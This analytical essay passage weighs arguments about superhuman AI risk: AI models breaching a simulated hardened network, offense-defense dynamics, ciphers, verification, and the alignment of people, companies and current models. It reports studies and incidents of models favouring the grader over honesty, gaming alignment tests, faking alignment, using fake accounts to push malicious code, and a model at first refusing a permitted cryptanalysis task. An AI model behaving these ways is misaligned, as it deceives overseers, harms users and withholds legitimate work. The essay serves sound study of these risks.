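### Two AI models against a hardened network

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published a better source case than any of these, in which AI systems attacked a network that followed good security practice. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK’s hardest AI hacking test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

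The institute had spent five months on the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, this one contained no deliberate weak path for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that no model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

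The models started on a computer that could reach the network, but they had no login for it. They had to recover a scrambled copy of the password for the chief administrator of the research department's Windows systems. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they were given only this objective. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

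Twelve successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%, so luck doesn't explain the result. But the test was easier than an attack on a well-defended company in several ways:

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The models' safeguards against misuse were off | Members of the public might not get the same help from them |
| Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI was responding to incidents | Nobody would act on an alarm |
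| A mistake in the router let the models pose as machines inside the network | They could skip the step of breaking into the outer servers |
| Some Windows protections for login secrets were off, because they ran badly in the simulation | Those secrets may have been easier to steal |
| The software had no fixes from September 2026 or later | Some known flaws may have been open |

The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real staff and no forgotten old equipment. It could be easier or harder to attack than a real network, because staff can notice an intruder but also fall for a phishing email.

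The router mistake weakens the result but is also informative. Specialists spent five months trying to secure a small network and still left an unintended opening, and most companies have larger networks and less time.

Both Astra models ranked well above GPT-5.6 Sol on the test. The institute compared the models only with one another, so the test doesn't show how they rank against the best human hackers. The institute considers its results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both models. A model qualifies for that rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a goal.

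Even so, GPT-6 Astra fails at many attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Zero Energy also had no staff for the models to hide from. Where defenders are watching, the ability to stay hidden could decide the outcome. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps, and each step has a 10% chance of alerting someone who then cuts the attacker off. Even if the attacker never fails at anything technical, it gets through all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9^20). If it halves the risk of detection at each step, it gets through 36% of the time. Fifteen hours is also a long time to go unnoticed by a team like the water company's, which isolated machines within minutes, though it would have made no difference at the government body.

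Under the *dayo* limit, the result supports the conclusion that a more able AI could break into Zero Energy under the same conditions. Finding out how often today's models could break into a network with alert defenders would take another test. That test is urgent because an attacker with a million dollars could pay for about 6,000 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and look for organisations where nobody answers the alarm.

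### What happens when both sides improve?

Defenders can use AI too, so the threshold may move. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding software flaws, attackers may gain at first and defenders later, because a program contains only a finite number of flaws. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, and the attacker can use the ones the defender missed. As both search more thoroughly, the defender will have already fixed nearly every flaw the attacker finds.

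A simple invented model shows why. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds each with probability p, and the defender finds each with probability q, independently of the attacker. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it, then on average:

flaws the attacker can use = N × p × (1 − q)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides are equally good at finding them. The middle column below shows how many the attacker can use. As both sides improve, that number rises to 25, when each finds half the flaws, and then falls.

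| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every fix is installed in time | Usable flaws if 26% of fixes are installed in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 44 |
| 90% | 9 | 69 |
| 99% | 1 | 74 |

The last column replaces q with 0.26q because a fix protects only the machines that have it. The 26% comes from Verizon's figure for flaws that attackers were known to be using, so it is only a rough guide to fixes in general. At that rate, the defenders never gain their later advantage, and better searching by both sides gives the attacker more flaws to use. In this model, the number of usable flaws starts to fall only if more than half of the fixes are in place before the attack.

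Even the cases in the top and bottom rows of the middle column aren't safe, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If there is one usable flaw on average, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

The argument also doesn't apply to every technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation between military technologies, with missiles probably favouring the attacker as investment grows. The number of flaws in software also isn't fixed, because programmers keep writing new code. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that there are already more flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If so, attackers' limited capacity protects many organisations today, and cheap AI hackers would remove that protection long before the flaws ran out.

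So far, 2026 fits the first half of the defenders' hopes. In May the NCSC, in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), told organisations to expect a wave of fixes for decades of neglected problems, which has since arrived. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large vendors were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit flaws, but the head of the NCSC warned that one was a real prospect.

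Defenders who find a flaw first still have to get the fix installed in time. Suppose researchers use AI to find a critical flaw in software that most websites run, and the developers publish a fix before any attacker knows about the flaw. Every website still has to install the fix before attackers work out how to use the flaw.

Once a fix is released, attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. According to OffSeq's summary of the Verizon report, the time from a flaw becoming known to a working attack has fallen from months to hours. An organisation that took the median 43 days to apply a fix would be exposed for nearly all of that time.

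The slow part of defence is often the part that needs the least intelligence. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. For example, an attacker can let an AI try anything, but a hospital can't let one restart its machines without approval. A more intelligent AI would still need that approval, although people might be readier to give it.

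Attackers seem to be using AI mainly to do more of what they already did. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses involved was new, and the tools gave attackers no ability that they couldn't have had before. AI changed the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks. Here too, more attempts make it more likely that one succeeds, and basic precautions would have helped a good deal.

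*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side AI favours overall, since the aim is to help defenders either way. A-fortiori arguments depend more on who has the better AI. The model above assumes both sides are equally good at finding flaws. If the attacker instead finds 99% of the 100 flaws and the defender finds 50%, the attacker can use about 50 of them, even if every fix is installed immediately.

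Criminals can generally use only released or stolen models, so defenders may be able to keep up with them or stay ahead. A superhuman AI that turns on its own developers is different, because it may be better at finding flaws than anything else they have. The developers could ask it to search their software before it has any chance to attack, and fix whatever it reports. This would help only if it reported everything it found, so the developers would again have to work out whether it was lying.

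### A cipher that ability doesn't help to break

Some protections don't depend on defenders staying ahead of attackers. The clearest example is the one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message and never reuses any part of the key.

To encrypt the message YES, number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and pick three letters at random as the key, say KQD. Then add each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, and subtract 26 if the sum goes past 25:

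| | First letter | Second letter | Third letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Y = 24 | E = 4 | S = 18 |
| Key | K = 10 | Q = 16 | D = 3 |
| Sum | 34 − 26 = 8 | 20 | 21 |
| Encrypted message | I | U | V |

The recipient, who also has the key, subtracts it and gets YES back. An eavesdropper sees only IUV and can try all 17,576 possible keys. The key KQD gives YES, but VUX gives NAY, and every other three-letter message also has exactly one key that produces IUV. Since all keys were equally likely, IUV gives the eavesdropper no reason to prefer one message to another.

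The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this holds in general:

P(message | encrypted message) = P(message)

The left side is the probability of a message for someone who has seen the encrypted version, and the right side is its probability for someone who hasn't. An eavesdropper who was 70% sure the message was YES before seeing IUV is still 70% sure afterward. A superintelligence might start with a better guess because it knows the sender well, but it can't improve that guess by studying IUV, because those letters contain no information about the message except its length.

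The hacking argument works only if there is a level of skill at which any attacker gets in. No level of skill is enough to read IUV without the key, so the argument's first premise is false in that case. Most encryption in daily use has no such guarantee. It relies on calculations that nobody knows how to do quickly enough, and in 2026 AI found faster attacks on some of them.

The guarantee holds only while everyone follows the rules. If the sender reuses a key, the attacker's ability matters again. Suppose the sender uses KQD for a second message, WAR, which becomes GQU. An eavesdropper can subtract GQU from IUV, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages. Anyone who guesses that the first is YES can then work out that the second is WAR. With longer messages, few pairs of sensible texts fit the difference, so a skilled codebreaker can often recover both. Soviet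 agencies reused pages of their pads in the 1940s, and American and British codebreakers read some of the messages as a result.

The pad also protects only a message's secrecy. An attacker who knows that the message is YES, and can intercept it, can replace IUV with XQB. The recipient then subtracts the key and reads NAY. The attacker can work out how far to shift each letter by comparing YES with NAY, without knowing the key. Preventing this requires a separate check that the message is genuine.

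Somebody also has to make the key, carry it to the recipient, store it and destroy it. A superhuman attacker would ignore the cipher and attack the machine that generates the random letters, the courier, or the recipient's screen. Its success against these targets would again depend on its ability.

### What does a proof about software prove?

Formal verification gives software a similar kind of guarantee. Engineers write a specification, which is an exact description of what a program should do, and then prove mathematically that the code meets it for every possible input, including those no one has tested. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that its C code matches its specification.

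Suppose a program controls the door to a server room, and its specification is that the door unlocks only if the number on a visitor's card is on a list. If the proof that the program meets this specification is correct, no attacker, however intelligent, can find a number that isn't on the list but opens the door, because no such number exists. The defenders have then removed every flaw of this type from the finite stock that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe.

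The attacker can still get through the door in ways that leave the proof intact:

- Copy a card whose number is on the list, or persuade the person who keeps the list to add a number.
- Interfere with the chip, since the proof assumes that the hardware follows instructions correctly.
- Cut the power, if the lock opens in a power failure.
- Walk in behind somebody else. The specification covers when the door unlocks and leaves out how long it stays open.

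The first of these targets people, the second targets hardware, and the last two exploit things missing from the specification. A superhuman AI might be especially good at noticing such omissions. The original seL4 proof was also limited, because it assumed that the processor worked as described and that the compiler translated C into machine instructions correctly.

The a-fortiori argument may fail for each verified part but still succeed for the whole system if the attacker can choose where to attack. Defenders respond by leaving as little as possible outside the proofs. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a level 5 building for running valuable AI models. It would have strict partitions between systems, verified rules for how they communicate, and data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. An attacker who can send data in through a diode cannot get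 data back out through it, however clever the attacker is.

The RAND design limits connections and keeps software fixed, which would rule out much of what customers now do with AI. The model's answers also have to leave the system somehow, and an AI inside could misuse that channel even if the partitions worked as designed.

People also carry secrets out in their heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to attack the ideas behind AI systems, rather than their weights. Some of those ideas are short enough to leak in a brief conversation or through a glimpse of a screen, and verifying the software would not prevent such leaks.

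## If we cannot align people, companies or today's AI, can we align superhuman AI?

Walls, lie detectors and ciphers matter much less if the AI isn't trying to get past them. Developers hope to achieve this by aligning the AI. Many people think alignment is hopeless because we have failed to align people, companies and today's AI models, which all look easier to align.

### What would count as aligning a person?

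The LessWrong post that proposed aligning a politician first, and concluded that we can't, didn't define success. Nobody has made politicians want exactly what voters want, and voters don't all want the same thing anyway. But if success means getting politicians to behave tolerably most of the time, many democracies manage it with elections, courts and newspapers.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts discusses this more modest kind of success in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She points out that even particularly evil people rarely do anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. She suspects that incentives would restrain fewer kinds of AI, since an AI may be more capable than we are. This makes the human record less comforting. Courts and elections work because any one politician is weak compared with everybody else, which might not be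 true of a superhuman AI.

We are much worse at giving people the *goals* we want them to have. Many parents fail at this, largely because they have so little control. They can't design the child's brain, they influence only some of the child's experiences, and they can't go back to age six and try again. A state has even less control over its citizens. Parents don't usually fail because the child is too clever for them, and bright children aren't obviously harder to bring up well than dull ones. So an AI's greater intelligence doesn't by itself make the argument stronger.

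An AI's developers choose what it reads and what they reward. If they dislike the result, they can throw it away, or return to an earlier copy and train that differently. Grace adds that if people also learn their values largely from examples, AI trained on human values might differ from us about as much as we differ from one another. Developers could probably do better than that by using more data. They also don't need a method that works on every possible AI, because one good model is enough.

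However, choosing how to train an AI isn't the same as choosing the goals it ends up with. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example in which an AI earned rewards for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right. Its developers had chosen every level and every reward, but they couldn't see the problem in its scores until someone moved the coin.

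Trying again helps only if developers can recognise a good result. Suppose 30% of training runs produce a model with acceptable goals. Ten independent runs would have a 97% chance of producing at least one good model. But if every good model passes the developers' tests and so do half of the bad ones, a model that passes has only a 46% chance of being good.

Ability matters here because a misaligned AI may succeed in pretending to be aligned. Grace thinks the gap between the goals developers want and the goals they get is probably very small, unless training produces an AI that understands its situation and fakes the right goals until it is free. Its real goals could then be almost anything. A small child couldn't keep up that pretence for years, but a superhuman AI might, depending on how well we can detect its lies.

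Parents and children also share most of their concepts, so a parent can at least explain what good behaviour is. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants had been able to set humans' goals. In one scenario, the ants have made humans take deep satisfaction in killing anteaters, so humans farm anteaters and release them beside ant colonies for the pleasure of spearing them. The ants could not have ruled this out in advance, because they have no idea what a farm is. Conitzer sets aside whether alignment is feasible and asks only whether the weaker side could say what it wants. If an AI were as far above us as we are above ants, our failures with people would understate the difficulty. He suspects that many researchers who talk about aligning superintelligence have a smaller gap in mind.

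### Why haven't companies destroyed the world?

Both pessimists and sceptics use companies as a source case. Pessimists say that we can't stop companies from polluting rivers or misleading their customers, so we surely can't control something cleverer. Grace draws nearly the opposite lesson. She takes the standard argument that AI will cause a catastrophe and replaces the AI with a corporation:

1. Corporations are likely to pursue goals, because that is economically valuable.
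2. Their goals will probably be disastrous for us. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals that humanity would want, and a goal such as maximising revenue can be useful for a while and still do terrible harm in the end.
3. Corporations can do far more than any individual, so they will take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually accumulating power and resources.

Hardly anyone believes this conclusion. Corporations cause real problems, but people and other organisations have mostly kept them under some sort of control. Grace says that if the argument fails for corporations, it can't be sufficient for AI either.

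Whether companies are more capable than the AI depends on which AI we mean. Grace writes about systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable human", and a large company can do many things that no such individual could. She mentions that the first atomic bombs took a hundred thousand people several years, even with someone as clever as John von Neumann among them. But a superintelligence in Google DeepMind's sense would be more capable than most companies. As with the locksmith, companies' failure to take over the world is little evidence of what something more capable than a company could do.

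Grace anticipates three replies: companies are made of people, they aren't smart enough, and they aren't coherent enough. She answers that the argument about AI should then mention these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to companies. This demand is fair, and pessimists can partly meet it.

A company can do almost nothing unless its staff cooperate. If its directors decided to poison a city, they would need chemists, drivers and accountants, any of whom could refuse, resign or call the police. Most employees also have families who could be harmed along with everyone else. A company staffed by copies of one AI would lack this check if the copies shared the company's goals. It might still depend on people for repairs and electricity, but those people might not know what they were helping with.

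Internal conflict also limits companies. Managers protect their own departments, shareholders want dividends while executives want a bigger headquarters, and a plan that needs ten years of secrecy has to survive several changes of leadership. As with Karnofsky's population of AIs, we don't know how much better copies of one model would coordinate than people do. If they quarreled as much as people, the comparison with companies would be much more reassuring.

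These replies explain why a badly aligned AI could be more dangerous than a badly aligned company. But neither they nor the example of companies shows that an AI's goals would be bad, which is the second step of the argument. We give a company its goals through laws, contracts and bonuses, while developers give an AI its goals by adjusting the numbers inside it. The failure of one method is weak evidence about the other. Grace concludes that catastrophe from AI is a reasonable worry, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

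### Do the faults of today's models grow?

Today's models are a much closer comparison than people or companies, because developers train them with methods that they may also use on superhuman AI. How badly these methods are failing depends on the standard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which a first scan had flagged for possible internet access. The search found the four known break-ins and no others as serious. So Anthropic can't yet make its models behave well every time, but they don't usually behave badly.

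To argue from these failures to superhuman AI, we have to assume that alignment gets harder as models become more capable, and that our methods won't improve fast enough to compensate. Some faults come from too little ability. A model that misunderstands what a user wants will probably do so less often as it improves. Other faults, such as finding loopholes, require ability, so we expect those to get worse.

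One of AI's faults, its ignorance of human values, seems to have shrunk. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand those values. The dominant approach then was to let an AI learn by trial and error in simulations, which taught it nothing about what people care about. Language models instead learn from huge amounts of human writing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough, says they understand our values "fairly innately now". David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, partly because current models are better aligned than he had expected.

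Understanding what people want is different from caring about it, though, and a con artist needs to understand people very well.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or just whatever the grader rewards. Nobody can tell which from the model's behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right things, so the researchers tested what models do when the two conflict.

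To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed:

1. They had an AI write thousands of fake documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, about a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents, so that it came to believe them.
3. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse.
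4. They gave both copies the same coding task, in which the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise.

They avoided putting the grader's preferences in the instructions, because a capable model might have recognised this as a test. They also needed the leadership to want the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Otherwise a model might assume that the developers want whatever the grader rewards, and follow the grader out of loyalty to the developers.

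They did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, one from early and one from late in the same training run. The figures are the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

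The later version gave far more weight to the grader's preferences, and its written reasoning often made this choice explicit. The trend was similar for trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and OpenAI's leadership. Its choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little.

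This is good evidence that a fault can grow during training, but the trend tracks the amount of reinforcement learning, not ability itself. It was stronger on some tasks than on others. All the versions came from one run of an older model without safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to get worse, because pleasing the grader scores well almost everywhere and companies are rapidly increasing this kind of training.

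The table also shows that the late version broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, less often than the early version under either belief. More training made the model *more* honest as long as it thought honesty would score well. A model like this will behave well if its graders reward the right things and it believes they are watching. Both conditions become harder to meet when the model does work that no grader can properly check.

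The usual way to correct a mistaken goal is to add training examples that expose it, for example by moving the coin. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work on a model that seeks high scores. If the grader rewards the right behaviour in the new examples, such a model will produce that behaviour and score as well as one that cares about doing right.

For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether a model that does better on alignment tests is better aligned. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagree about whether newer Claude models behave better because of improved training or because they can tell they are being tested. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a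 similar complaint about alignment benchmarks in general, since companies may have taught their models to game them.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic rejects inferring from current models either that later ones will be aligned or that they won't. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from November 2025, he calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. He once estimated a 5 to 10% chance of catastrophe from models that become misaligned just by learning to predict text. He has since lowered that estimate to between 1 and 5% because much larger models still show no sign of such misalignment.

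His other worries have not shrunk as much, because he thinks we have met only the easy versions of them. Researchers can still read what a model did and see whether it was wrong, but this may stop being possible once the work is beyond them. Misaligned models so far have also been bad at hiding their misalignment, often writing out their plans in their reasoning. Hubinger suggests that some of them were playing a character from fiction about evil AI, which would explain melodramatic behaviour such as blackmail. A more capable model could convincingly imitate how a real superintelligence might behave, which would be much harder to catch. He was most concerned about training on long projects such as running a business, where acquiring money and influence helps a model succeed. Companies had done little of this training, so the threat had hardly had a chance to appear.

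### When a model is safe because it is weak

Optimists can argue from current models too. No AI has caused a catastrophe so far, and most people find the models helpful, so perhaps their successors will be safe as well.

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the dangers of its own models. The company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected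 a higher risk.

Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part, but removed nothing.

A catastrophe of this kind requires a model that tries to cause harm and succeeds. If we treat the model's willingness and its ability as separate:

risk = chance that it tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

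Suppose one model has a 20% chance of trying and a 1% chance of succeeding if it tries, while another has a 0.5% chance of trying and a 40% chance of succeeding. Both pose the same 0.2% risk today. If both become capable enough to succeed 80% of the time but are no more likely to try, the risk from the first rises to 16% and the risk from the second to only 0.4%.

We can't tell from a record without catastrophes whether models have been safe because of their goals or because they were weak. If it was because they were weak, we can infer that weaker models with the same goals would be safe too, but we can't infer anything about stronger ones. Similarly, the fact that a toddler can't reach the medicine cupboard is no reason to leave it unlocked when she is six.

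Anthropic's documents recognise the problem. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low, and extended that judgement to future models only within a stated scope. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", but the report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Models may not stay weak for much longer in related areas either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from AI automating AI research was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

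Evidence that a model is *unwilling* to do harm would be more useful, because it might still hold when the model's successors are stronger. But a model that has never had a real chance to seize power hasn't shown that it would turn one down. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, regards this as the most fundamental difficulty. Developers can test a model only in situations where it couldn't succeed at anything terrible, and then have to rely on it to behave equally well in situations where it could. They can't safely test it in those situations, because a single failure might be catastrophic.

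RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, thinks it about 90% likely that today's AI does roughly what developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases. If it does, he thinks there is an 80% chance that this will remain true up to early superintelligence. Even then, he believes the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment would be above 10%, because of the rare exceptions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, asked in reply whether the first claim would have been true of human slaves. They presumably did what their owners wanted nearly all the time, but this didn't show what they would have done if they had had the power to refuse.

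Developers can make the leap smaller by making each model only slightly more capable than the last. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, told Transformer that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". This has worked reasonably well so far, because the mistakes have been visible and survivable. But Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode", since the models aren't really superhuman yet. Even with small steps, some model will be the first that could do serious damage if it tried. Carlsmith hopes that by then researchers will have studied similar but harmless transitions, in which a model gains new options it could abuse without doing serious damage. He hopes this will have taught them to predict what a model does with new options.

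## If the best human experts have failed, will AI fail too?

Planning for the first model that could do serious damage makes sense only if such a model will exist. Many sceptics doubt that one will, because very clever people often fail to get what they want. In his 2016 talk, the web developer Cegłowski asks how Stephen Hawking would get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could study the cat's behaviour and look for ways to persuade it, but if it didn't want to go in, "there's nothing Hawking can do about it".

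Cegłowski anticipates the objection that the example is unfair because Hawking was disabled. He replies that an AI on a server would have no body, so it would have to get its way by talking. He adds a version with Einstein, whom he describes as burly. Einstein could use force, but that would be muscle instead of intelligence, and the cat might do pretty well against it.

In the 1930s, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were troubling farmers. The birds scattered, and the soldiers gave up. The argument is that a superhuman AI could lose to humans in the same way that the army lost to emus.

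In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. MIRI argues that Einstein wouldn't need force if he had time to train the cat with rewards, and that an AI without a body could hire someone online to put the cat in the carrier. It adds that people are easier to influence with words than cats are, because they act on abstract ideas and can be hired or blackmailed. As for the emus, MIRI thinks repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, for example, but now use traps, poison and birth control.

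Rats still live in most cities, so the more intelligent side can take a very long time to win. MIRI attributes this partly to what we want, since we could probably engineer a disease to kill all the rats but worry about what else it would do.

The same is true of the cat. Owners of ordinary intelligence get cats to the vet every day, so the source claim is false as a general statement. Owners who fail usually do so because they don't want to hurt the cat or miss work. Someone who didn't care what happened to the cat would have much less trouble. The real campaign against the emus, in 1932, was also small, with a few soldiers and two machine guns. Australia could have sent far more, but the wheat wasn't worth it. Bounties later led hunters to kill tens of thousands of emus.

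These examples are therefore partly evidence about how hard people tried. An AI might hold back from harming us, as owners do with their cats, but that would depend on its goals. Cegłowski makes a separate argument about goals, using the example of a brilliant roommate who did little except play World of Warcraft. If an AI were like the roommate, we would be safe because it didn't try, however able it was.

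### What follows from a failure

Even if Hawking had done everything he could, the argument would have a formal gap, the same one as in inferring from a locksmith's failure that a better locksmith would fail. Its premises are:

1. There is a level of ability such that anyone with that much or more can get the cat into the carrier.
2. Hawking has less than that.
3. A superhuman AI has more ability than Hawking.

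We can't infer from a human expert's failure whether a more capable AI will also fail. If a task requires an ability level of 10 and Hawking's is 6, an AI at 8 would fall short but an AI at 12 would not, even though both are more capable than Hawking.

Falling short of the level of ability in the first premise doesn't guarantee failure either. The premise makes that level sufficient for success, and Duarte d'Almeida points out that treating it as necessary would be a fallacy. For example, an AI that was bad at handling cats could still succeed by paying a neighbour with thick gloves to do it.

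Another argument in Cegłowski's talk has a better form. He says that "we can't even build a secure webcam", and asks how we could then give a sound morality to an AI that keeps rewriting itself, with only one chance to get it right. Here the same people fail at an easy task and face a harder one, so we can infer that they would fail at the harder one too, provided they failed at the first for lack of ability. But webcams may be insecure mainly because buyers want them cheap. MIRI accepts the argument, and takes it as a reason to design AI so that nobody has to get everything right the first time.

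Expert failure is still evidence that a task is hard. As a rough illustration of how much evidence, suppose a task's difficulty is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and anyone whose ability at least matches the difficulty succeeds. If the best experts have an ability of 50 and fail, the difficulty must be above 50.

| AI's ability | Its chance before we know about the experts | Its chance once we know they failed |
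|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 20% |
| 75 | 75% | 50% |
| 90 | 90% | 80% |

The experts' failure greatly lowers the chance that a slightly better AI will succeed, but it makes little difference to a far better one unless the task may be impossible. If there was an even chance from the start that nobody could do it, the failure cuts the far better AI's chance from 45% to 27%. So to judge what a failure implies, we need some idea of how far ahead the AI is, whether the task can be done at all, and whether the experts used all their ability.

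### How hard had anyone looked?

In 2026 AI attempted many things that human experts had failed to do. One was to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme for proving who sent a message. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (Leiden University, 2026) explains that HAWK's designers, who included researchers at the university, meant it to resist attacks by future quantum computers. After two years of expert review, HAWK had reached the third round of a competition to choose new US standards.

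Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice such as how to keep track of ideas. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but had left open whether this could be done. One copy of the model rejected the idea as infeasible, but a second copy made it work and convinced the first.

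The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Breaking the smallest version should have taken about 2^64 steps but now takes about 2^38, or 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are still impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but it would also reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement (The Hacker News (2026)).

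The cryptographer Matthew Green writes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that the attack on HAWK needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of well-known tools. He also thinks too few people have studied the problems behind this type of cryptography for us to be sure that no good attacks remain. If so, the attack was missed during HAWK's two years of review more because few experts had looked than because experts couldn't have found it. AI's success would then be weak evidence that it has overtaken the world's cryptographers.

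Experts have looked much harder at AES, the cipher that protects most of the world's internet traffic and has been a US standard since 2001. When Anthropic asked the model to improve on the known attacks, it refused at first, applying the sceptics' argument from human failure to itself. It wrote that there was "nothing easy to find" because AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence".

A researcher told the model to try anyway and sent it a few encouraging messages. Within days it had found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but only on a weakened version of AES that scrambles the message seven times instead of ten. Nobody could carry out even that attack, because it takes about 2^89 operations and the attacker must first trick the victim into encrypting 2^105 chosen messages. The full cipher is as safe as before, but the model had been wrong to conclude from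 people's failure that there was nothing left to find.

Green trusts AES partly because designers of such ciphers deliberately make them messy, which leaves an attacker little structure to exploit. Systems like HAWK need a neat mathematical object with a hidden way to reverse it, and that neatness gives an attacker something to work on. This kind of argument gives better grounds than experts' past failures for expecting AI to struggle, because it concerns the task itself.

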